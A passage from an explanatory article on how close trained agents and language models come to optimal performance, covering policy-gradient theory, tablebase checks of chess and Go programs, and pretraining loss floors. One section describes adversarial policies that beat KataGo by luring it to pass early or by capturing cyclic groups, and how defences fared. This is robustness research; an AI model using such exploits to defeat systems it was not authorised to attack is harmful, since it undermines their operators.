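updates to bring the average regret across states down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. Here η is the learning rate, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The exponent is itself an exponential in 1/(1 − γ). The gradient is exact, the policy starts with equal probabilities, and episodes start in every state equally often, so neither sampling noise nor a bad start is to blame.

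The tasks contain a chain of states in which later decisions depend on earlier ones. While the policy is still learning the earlier states, the right action at a later state loses probability, and the longer this lasts, the longer that probability takes to recover. The time needed to learn each main state is at least about the time needed for the one two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one main state takes 1,000 updates, the main states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

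These tasks are contrived, and changing the algorithm avoids the problem. In the tabular softmax case, natural policy gradient removes the factor π(a) from the push, so the best action in the plateau example would get a push of 0.101 instead of 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, this method reaches a regret of ε within 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states there are. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, that is 2,000 updates. Li and colleagues see this as a reason for the practical success of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm derived from natural policy gradient.

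Another common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. Mei and colleagues showed that the bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, but it also changes which policy is optimal, as the KL penalty did at the junction. Undoing that change requires weakening the bonus, and their theory of how to weaken it is incomplete.

### When the gradient comes from samples

Computing an exact gradient requires the reward of every action, including those the policy has never taken. In practice, a learner receives only the reward of the action it took. In the basic sampled update for a bandit, if action a earns reward R, its parameter rises by η(1 − π(a))R, and the parameter of every other action b falls by ηπ(b)R. On average, this update equals the exact gradient step. In the plateau example, the best action's parameter increases by a large amount about once in a thousand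 tries and decreases by a tiny amount the rest of the time.

An action that the policy never tries is never directly reinforced. If its probability is one in a million, the chance of missing it in 100,000 tries is 0.999999 to the power 100,000, or about 90 per cent, and the data then contain no sign that the action gets more reward than the others. Probabilities this low arise easily when a task has several steps, since three successive choices with a probability of one in a hundred each have a combined probability of one in a million.

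The basic update still reaches the optimum of a bandit if it runs forever. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved this for small constant learning rates in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant learning rate, assuming that no two actions have the same average reward. Updates in favour of an action a contain the factor 1 − π(a), so they shrink as the policy becomes nearly certain of that action. As a result, the probabilities of the other actions can't fall faster than about 1/t, where t is the number of tries. The sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, so the policy tries every action infinitely often. This exploration is very weak, since an action with a probability of exactly 1/t would come up only about seven times between the thousandth try and the millionth.

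Natural policy gradient fixes training with exact gradients, but it does not slow down in this way, so it can fail with sampled ones. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) tested it on a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting with a probability of about 0.006 on the best action. Some of the sampled runs settled on an inferior policy. A few chance draws of a mediocre action can raise its probability so much that the method may never try the best one again. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proved that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the optimum from its own samples only if it commits slowly to inferior actions.

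According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), subtracting the policy's current average reward from each sampled reward restores convergence at a rate of 1/t. This baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, while the variance of the gradient estimates remains unbounded.

Good behaviour during learning, as well as in the limit, requires slower updates. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) gives a bound on accumulated losses that requires a learning rate proportional to the square of the smallest gap between the best action's reward and another's. If that gap halves, the learning rate must fall to a quarter of its previous value.

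### What survives with neural networks

Unlike a table, which gives each state its own parameters, a network shares parameters across states, so an update for one state changes the policy in others. The network may also be unable to represent the optimal policy. In *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved that natural policy gradient still converges to a global optimum for very wide two-layer networks if the samples are independent. For plain policy gradient, they proved convergence only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and needed further conditions to show that such points are optimal. These proofs don't cover modern game players and language models, because their networks have many layers and successive states in a real episode depend on each other.

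Even in simpler models, it is unclear what a network must be able to represent for training to reach the optimum. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) finds that, for policies built from a fixed set of features, plain softmax policy gradient can reach the optimum even when the features can't reproduce the rewards, as long as some suitable linear function of the features ranks the actions in the right order. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) likewise argues that the size of the representation error doesn't determine whether training succeeds. This is encouraging for networks, which never represent rewards perfectly, but the result assumes exact gradients and a fixed set of features.

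Agarwal and colleagues give the most useful account of how the various shortfalls combine. For natural policy gradient with limited data and an imperfect class of policies, the regret after T iterations is, up to constant factors, at most

√[(κ × E + D × B) / (1 − γ)³] + 1/((1 − γ)√T).

The last term is the error from stopping early. With γ at 0.9, it falls to 0.1 after 10,000 iterations, so stopping early need not add much error with this method. E is the error from limited data, which falls with the square root of the number of samples, and κ is a factor that depends on the features. B is the average squared error that would remain with unlimited data because the policy class can't represent the values exactly.

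D is the mismatch ratio from before, and it multiplies B because B is an average over the states used in training. Suppose B is 0.0001, γ is 0.9 and the largest possible return is 10. If D is 1, the floor on the bound is about 0.3. If an optimal policy spends a hundred times as much time in some state as training does, the floor is 3.2, and more iterations won't lower it. The trained policy may do much better than this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

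Changes after training affect the bound in the same way. If the system later meets situations that were rare in training, a weaker guarantee still holds. If those situations never occurred in training, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, as with the robot placed in a corridor it never entered in training.

### Why supervised training is easier

When a network learns from labelled examples, the usual objective is the log probability it assigns to the correct answer. For a softmax policy, the gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is then 1 − π(a). At a probability of 0.001 this is 0.999, about ten thousand times the gradient that the reward objective gave the best action on the plateau. As the probability of the correct answer falls, the supervised gradient grows, while the reward gradient shrinks. Supervised training also needs no exploration, because the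 label supplies the answer.

Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, even if the labels are random. This is more an observation than a theorem, because their supervised objectives also have complicated shapes. A reinforcement-learning system, by contrast, can perform far below the optimum even in situations it trained on, because the data it collected may never have included the right action.

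### Recent theory for language models

In reinforcement learning on a language model, each prompt is like a separate bandit whose actions are the astronomical number of possible answers. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero if the model's sampled answers all earn nearly the same reward. This includes prompts on which the model nearly always fails, even though they have the most room for improvement. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) likewise says that convergence guarantees are hard to extend to this setting because rewards that record only success or failure carry very little information about the gradient.

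Policy gradient can be extremely slow to approach the optimum even from a good starting model. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case with one prompt and a base model that gives an optimal answer at least one time in six. Twenty-five samples from that model would include an optimal answer about 99 per cent of the time. Yet policy gradient, even with exact gradients, first drives the probability of the optimal answer almost to zero while the expected reward rises. The number of updates it needs to reach a regret of ε grows exponentially with 1/√ε. They call this coverage collapse, and it is a more extreme version of the plateau with three actions.

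A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is also too weak to stop the collapse in time. Huang and colleagues instead apply a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy. Each round, if solved exactly, multiplies every answer's probability by exp(c × reward), where c is a constant, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The best answers therefore gain on all the others in every round. With c = 1, the best action in the plateau example would overtake the second after 70 rounds.

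Training solves each round only approximately, but Huang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of PPO and similar algorithms still reach near-optimal policies in a reasonable number of steps. They assume that training adjusts a single linear layer on top of fixed features, and that the reward is a linear function of those features. In practice, developers usually update many layers, and a reward such as the correctness of a mathematical proof may not be linear in the features.

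*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) uses a similar linear model to calculate how much exploration training needs. If only a completely correct answer earns a reward, and the base model does no better than guessing, the worst-case number of rewards that training must sample grows like kᴺ for an answer of N tokens with k options each. With 10 options and 20 tokens, that is 10²⁰. If training can check each token as the model produces it, the number is N × k, or 200. In the same linear model, the number of examples that supervised training needs hardly depends on the length of the answer.

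## How close do trained agents come where the optimum is known?

Theory guarantees little about large networks, so researchers have to measure how close training gets to the optimum. They need a task small enough that they can compute the optimal policy but large enough that a network has something to learn. They have compared trained agents with exact solutions in shortened video games, small board games, and chess and Go endgames.

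### Video games with a known best score

Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 environments from popular benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the video-game collection Procgen, and 33 MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent moves around a grid. For each environment, a program listed every state the agent could reach and the result of every action there. The researchers cut some games short to keep the number of states manageable, so episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. Nothing in the environments was random, so a fixed sequence of actions was enough for optimal play.

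They then trained networks on each environment for five million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 environments. DQN, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network, found one in 117. Neither algorithm succeeded in 36. These counts don't show how large the regret was in the failures, because a policy one point short of the best score counts as a failure just like one that learned nothing.

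To explain the pattern, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the average return from taking each action once and then acting uniformly at random until the end of the episode. In the warehouse with the original rewards, a right turn at the junction has a value of 7.17 and a left turn 6. In the corridor, a left turn has a value of 10 and a right turn 5.92. A robot that always takes the action with the higher value therefore goes right, then left, which is optimal, even though the values were calculated for a robot that moves at random after its first action.

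This doesn't always work. If the near shelf pays 8 instead of 6, the best route still leads to the far shelf, for a return of 9. But a robot that enters the corridor and then acts at random often turns back, so entering the corridor has a value of only 7.67. A robot that chooses its actions by these values goes to the near shelf instead.

In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy is optimal. PPO solved 80 of those 104, but only 15 of the other 51. So in 80 of PPO's 95 successes, an agent could have found the optimum by averaging the results of random play.

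#### The effective horizon

The robot that settled for the near shelf would choose better if it looked two moves ahead. If it compares all pairs of moves, and assumes random behaviour only after the second, then right followed by left is worth 9, which beats the near shelf's 8. Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple learning algorithm on this idea. At each step, it tries every sequence of k actions, continues each one with m random playouts, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience.

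The effective horizon, H, combines the two costs into one number:

H = k + log_A(m),

where m is the smallest number of playouts that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, and k is whichever depth makes the sum smallest. The total experience is then T² × A^H. In the worst case described earlier, with a single rewarded sequence, H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns a reward, H is small. It stays small even if all those rewards arrive together at the end of the episode, because the random playouts run to the end.

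For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. The formula gives about 180 million steps of experience, while the worst-case bound gives about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even the formula's bound is loose. It still helps to tell easy tasks from hard ones. With the best cut-off, it correctly classified 86 per cent of the environments as solved or unsolved by PPO, compared with 63 per cent for the worst-case bound.

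If training begins from a policy that already does something sensible, rather than from a random one, the playouts follow that policy and the effective horizon can shrink. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effective horizon predicted how much such a start helped PPO.

They also tested full-length versions of seven Atari games, which are too large to tabulate. Their simple algorithm beat both PPO and DQN in two of the games and at least one of them in three more. But these games were also deterministic, and the effective horizon doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar states. An agent doesn't need to generalise if it can memorise one good sequence of actions, but a chess player can't rely on a memorised sequence because the opponent chooses half the moves.

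### What search adds to a network

Many of the strongest board-game programs follow the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which learned by playing against itself. Its network outputs a policy and a value, an estimate of who will win. The program can play directly from the policy, but it normally runs a Monte Carlo tree search first. Each step of the search, called a simulation or a visit, follows a promising line of play to a position the search hasn't examined and uses the network to estimate its value. The policy guides which moves the search explores, and moves that lead to good values get more of the later visits.

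Databases called tablebases list the result of perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them in *On the Road to Perfection?* to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the AlphaZero type, on nine endings with three or four pieces. They tested every position in which a wrong move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake only if it did, for example by turning a win into a draw, so a slow win was as good as a fast one. They compared two snapshots of the network, one after only 60 updates from random play and the strongest available in May 2021. The search used 400 simulations per move.

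| Ending | Positions | Mistakes, early network | Early network with search | Strong network | Strong network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| All nine endings | 20,687,264 | 2,062,448 | 171,949 | 47,586 | 714 |

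The strong network makes a mistake in about one position in 435 without search and about one in 29,000 with it. Better training reduces the network's mistakes without search and also makes search more effective. Search cuts the early network's mistakes by a factor of 12 and the strong network's by a factor of 67, presumably because it relies on the network's own values for the positions it reaches.

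The remaining mistakes are more frequent in rarer kinds of position. Only 3.4 per cent of the queen-against-rook positions are draws, and the strong network without search made mistakes in about 2 per cent of those, compared with 0.15 per cent of the wins. Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by depth, meaning the number of moves to checkmate under best play (for a drawn position, the longest loss that a wrong move would allow). The network without search made mistakes more often at depths with fewer positions. This may be because it met fewer such positions in training, but Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase and left a count of Leela's training games to future work.

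Search removed every mistake at shallow depths, where it can quickly reach the end of the game. At greater depths it relies more on the network's values, which can lead it to the wrong move. In one position, the policy slightly preferred a winning pawn move, but the network gave a higher value to a king move that only draws. The search chose the king move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations. It switched to the pawn move only after about 2,700, once it had looked far enough ahead to confirm the win.

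#### Go endings

Chess endings with four pieces are very small problems, and the networks in that study date from 2021 or earlier. Husna and Müller (2025) note in *Analysing KataGo* that some five-piece endings were far too hard for even the strongest Leela network with deep search. They examine the same question for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. An exact solver exists for late Go positions in which safe stones divide the board into small, separate contests.

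The hardest of these were 22 problems from a mathematical book on Go endings. White can win each by half a point, but usually only one or two moves are correct. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58 per cent of the problems without search and 74 per cent with 100 visits. In modified versions with clearer boundaries between the local contests, the figures were 62 and 77 per cent.

Husna and Müller also generated easier positions, many with four to ten winning moves. On 126 positions from perfectly played games, the success rate was 94 per cent without search and 98 per cent with it. On 371 simplified versions of one large problem, the rate was above 99 per cent with or without search.

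A small error rate per move can still add up over a game, because one mistake is enough to lose against the exact solver. When KataGo played on from the 126 positions against the solver, using 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8 per cent of games.

As Husna and Müller raised the search budget from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, nearly all the visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40 per cent for every move, including the winning one.

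### Is the network too small, or is training at fault?

An agent may miss the optimum because its network can't represent the optimal policy, or because training didn't find it. Garrido Merchán (2026) points out in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* that some network can always represent optimal play in a finite game, because a network can contain a table with one entry for each position. The paper describes an exact network of this kind for two chess endings. Such a table would be impossibly large for full chess or Go, so the practical question is how much of optimal play a network of realistic size can represent.

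Garrido Merchán's other networks were compact, with weights that a language model wrote by hand, without any training. In the two chess endings, they found checkmate in one move in 84.9 and 100 per cent of cases, but succeeded in only 0.57 and 9.13 per cent of full games. A player with the same hand-written evaluation and a search two moves deep (one by each side) beat the compact network in every game tested. These results don't show what training could achieve, but they suggest that search helps so much because planning several moves ahead is hard to fit into one pass through a small network.

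Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, ran a more direct test using two games, Connect Four and Chomp. They kept the network and the search the same and changed only the training signal. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses.

After ordinary self-play training, Kong and colleagues had the Connect Four program play 60 games against itself. Every game contained mistakes, and 78.5 per cent of the moves matched the exact solver's choices. This standard is stricter than the one for the chess endings, because the solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move that wins slowly can count as a mistake. But some of the mistakes were serious by any standard. The first player can force a win in Connect Four by starting in the centre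 column. In one game that the paper prints in full, the program started elsewhere, which turned a won game into a lost one.

The training run used only 14,000 games (20 rounds of 700), while KataGo has trained on more than 95 million. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well an AlphaZero-style program could eventually play Connect Four, and the comparison between training signals is more informative.

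For that comparison, Kong and colleagues added a term to the loss that favours the solver's moves in positions from self-play.

| Game | Perfect games out of 60, self-play only | With solver's moves added | Matching moves, self-play only | With solver's moves added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 0 | 34 | 60.9% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 0 | 60 | 47.4% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 0 | 0 | 78.5% | 84.9% |

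On the larger Chomp board, the network and its search were evidently capable of perfect games, but self-play alone had failed to find the right moves. The improved program's success was limited to positions that good play leads to, and it still made six mistakes in 35 positions from random play on the same board. The experiment doesn't show why errors remained in Connect Four, since either a larger network or longer training might have removed them.

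Kong and colleagues also describe a flaw in the self-play signal. The network's value output is trained on who won each game, but if both players make mistakes, the winner may have been in a lost position earlier. In the 60 Connect Four games that the trained program played against itself, 814 positions were lost for the player to move, yet that player won from 117 of them. If the same happens in training games, it pushes the network's value for those positions in the wrong direction.

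Ordinary self-play did much better on square Chomp boards, where the first player can win with a simple rule. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The program followed this strategy in the sample games on square boards. On other rectangular boards, which have no comparably simple rule, it failed from the first move.

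The video-game results also suggest that agents miss the optimum because of how they are trained. DQN found the optimum in 24 of the 60 environments where PPO failed. An optimal policy in those environments is a list of at most 200 actions, which even a modest network can store, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

### Opponents that look for mistakes

A tablebase can show how often a program errs, but an opponent may steer the game towards positions where it errs. In a two-player zero-sum game, an optimal policy guarantees at least the result of perfect play by both sides, whoever the opponent is. A policy's exploitability is how much better than that result the best possible opponent can do against it. Nobody can compute this exactly for Go, but any opponent that reliably beats a program proves that the program's exploitability is high.

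In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary couldn't see KataGo's parameters, but it could query the network on any position, and used this to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go.

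Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which found a deeper weakness. It induces KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it all at once. KataGo's estimates of the safety of such cyclic groups are badly wrong. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. It also won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched program searching with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even with ten million visits per move, the unpatched program lost 72 per cent of its games.

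This adversary loses to amateur Go players, but human experts learned its method and used it to beat several superhuman programs. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

#### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. At first 0.08 per cent of self-play games started from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the networks could withstand new adversaries. They also tried a more thorough defence, alternately training KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds.

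| Network under attack | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
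| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board* and the 4 per cent figure from *Iterated adversarial training*. Both defences made KataGo harder to beat but still left it vulnerable. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the network it attacked. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that did not involve rings. KataGo gave away two stones in positions where the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing, and the attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

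The third defence was a different kind of network. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, had blamed the cyclic weakness on the inductive bias of the standard convolutional network, which processes the board through small overlapping patches. This is plausible because recognising a ring means connecting stones that are far apart. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which can relate distant points directly, but cyclic attacks beat it too.

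They now suspect that self-play causes the blind spot. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits a misjudged ring, so training doesn't correct the judgement. The partial success of the extra training positions supports this explanation. But after nine rounds of training against ring-building adversaries, KataGo still failed against variants that a human would find no harder. Adding examples evidently wasn't enough to teach the network a general rule about rings, so its inductive bias may still be part of the problem.

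#### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's public training run has continued, and contributors released stronger networks in March and April 2026. It is unknown whether cyclic attacks still work against them. Their greater strength is only weak evidence that the attacks would fail, because the network that lost to the original attack was already far stronger than any human.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but experts had already beaten it with the cyclic attack. Shin played conventionally, avoiding fights and securing territory, but he received a two-stone handicap. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, this gave him an 18.5-point lead at the start of the deciding game.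 Shin also had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Even a perfect player can lose from so far behind, so the match is better evidence of KataGo's lead over humans than of its distance from the optimum.

### Why rare positions resist search

Training and search together reduced Leela's mistakes in small chess endings by a factor of nearly 2,900. In Go, KataGo still lost games to an opponent that loses to amateurs, even with ten million visits per move. Search corrects a network's first judgement if it reaches the end of the game, or if the network judges later positions better than the current one. Most positions in a small chess ending meet one of these conditions. A Go position with a large ring of stones may meet neither until the capture is only a few moves away, because the network misjudges every position leading up to it for the same reason.

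The gap therefore depends on who chooses the positions. In self-play, KataGo mostly encounters the kinds of position it trained on, and its errors there are small enough for superhuman play. An adversary can make a rare kind of position come up in nearly every game, and the same network, with the same search, then loses most of the time.

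## How close do language models come to the best possible predictor?

A language model learns to predict text in pretraining without needing to explore, so it might get closer to its optimum than a game-playing policy does. This is hard to check because nobody knows the true probability of each next word. Researchers can measure a model's loss precisely, but they don't know the lowest loss possible.

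### The two parts of the loss

Suppose when customers at a café begin "I'd like a cup of", the next word is "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent. The loss on a word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4 has an expected loss of −0.7 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.4 = 0.632.

| Model's probability for "tea" | Expected loss | Entropy | Divergence |
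|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |

If p is the true probability of each word and q is the model's, the loss splits into two sums over the possible words:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q).

The sum that contains only p is the entropy of the text, which is the loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. The other sum is the KL divergence of the model from the true distribution. It is never negative and is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, so the divergence measures how far a predictor falls short of the best possible one, as regret does for a policy.

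The predictor with zero divergence is the Bayes-optimal predictor. Its loss in the café is still 0.611, because no predictor can be certain what a particular customer will say. It also doesn't put all its probability on the more likely word. The model in the last row puts too much probability on tea and has a higher loss than the model that gives the two words equal probability.

The entropy depends on the information available to the predictor. Suppose half the customers are regulars, who ask for tea 95 per cent of the time, and the others ask for it 45 per cent of the time. If the earlier text shows which kind of customer is speaking, the average entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.443, and a model that does not use this information has a divergence of at least 0.168.

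The entropy of text does not depend on how hard the next token is to work out. After the words "8051 is the product of the primes 83 and", the next number is certain to be 97, so the entropy is zero. It would also be zero if the text gave only the product of two 300-digit primes and the primes came next. The best possible predictor could therefore factor numbers that no existing computer can, so training approaches an ideal that may be impossible for any real network to reach.

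### Estimating the floor from a curve

The usual way to estimate the entropy of text is to train models of many sizes and see where their losses seem to level off. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term with N is the cost of a limited network, and the term with D is the cost of limited training. As both grow, the loss approaches the constant E, which Hoffmann and colleagues say should correspond to the entropy of natural text. Researchers call it the irreducible loss.

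"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated E, the best possible loss, at 1.69. To test the paper's theory, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94, about 0.25 above the estimated best possible loss.

The estimated distance between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss is much less certain than the loss itself. Suppose three models, each ten times as large as the last, have losses of 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. The improvement halves each time, so if that pattern continues, the loss will level off at 2, which is 0.125 below the largest model's loss. If the last measurement were 2.14, less than one per cent higher, extrapolating from the new ratio between improvements would put the floor at 2.054 and the remaining distance at 0.086, almost a third less.

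Real fits show the same sensitivity. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's figures and obtained an estimated floor, E, of about 1.82, which leaves Chinchilla only 0.16 above it. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, shifted every model's parameter count by the same amount and repeated the fit. Shifts of about 40 million parameters in opposite directions gave E values of 1.565 and 1.897. A model with a loss of 1.94 would have 0.37 left to gain under the first value and 0.04 under the second. This was a stress test rather than an estimate of the actual error, although researchers do disagree about whether to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the original advice on how to divide computing power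 between model size and data holds up well. Unlike that advice, any claim about the distance to the optimum requires an accurate estimate of the floor.

A more basic problem is that the fit can't distinguish randomness in the text from an ability that every model in the sample lacks. If none of the 400 models can factor large numbers, text that requires factoring them adds the same amount to every model's loss, and the fit includes that amount in E. A later model that learns to factor them would have a loss below E.

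### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record of its base models' losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Pachocki treats training as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and proposes that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

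According to overfeed.news' summary of OpenAI's post, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The summary says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent with GPT-4 and 47 per cent with the model at 0.76.

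Most of the recent fall in loss happened within a few months. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), published by the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the ratio ranges from four to ten depending on the fit.

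The shape of this curve calls for caution because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the held-out sample is small and the figures may not allow for a change of tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 8 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises by about 9 per cent, which could hide real progress in the middle of the curve. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the later acceleration, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated over that time all at once.

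#### What the record reveals about the distance

Every model in the record predicted the same text, so the entropy cancels when we subtract one loss from another. The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 therefore means that divergence from the true distribution fell by 0.15. Since no model's loss can be below the entropy, GPT-4 was at least 0.15 from the optimum.

The record gives no upper limit on the remaining divergence. If the entropy of OpenAI's code is 0.7, the model at 0.76 has removed 71 per cent of GPT-4's divergence and is close to the minimum possible loss. If the entropy is 0.4, the model has removed 29 per cent, and the divergence that remains is more than twice the amount removed. The estimates of E from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula can't be used here because they apply to different text and a different tokenizer.

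The plateau before 2026 shows why a flat stretch in such a curve is poor evidence of a floor. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The models that followed showed that there was still plenty to learn from pretraining, though someone looking at the curve in late 2025 could easily have concluded that there was almost nothing left.

Even an accurate figure for the remaining loss could be misleading, because the average gives little weight to rare tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires difficult reasoning, and a new model gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent instead of 1 per cent. That is a large change in ability, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.00046, about a week's progress at the pace of 2022 to 2025. A model's average loss could therefore be very close to the optimum while the model still lacks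 most of the abilities that distinguish the best predictor from an ordinary one.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's own loss curve, stresses that loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how much this matters for open-weight reasoning models. Among those with equally good base models, scores on a capabilities index still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in such indices to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss.

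### Tasks with a known best predictor

Researchers can avoid estimating the entropy of real text by generating artificial data from a known process, for which they can calculate the best predictor. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best predictor gives the next flip a (h + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads after h heads in n flips. After three heads in four flips, that is 4/6, or 67 per cent.

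A network can learn this rule from examples alone, through what researchers call meta-training. It trains on many sequences of flips, each from a new coin, to lower its loss on the next flip. Its parameters stay fixed during a sequence, so it can learn about a particular coin only by updating its internal state as it reads the flips.

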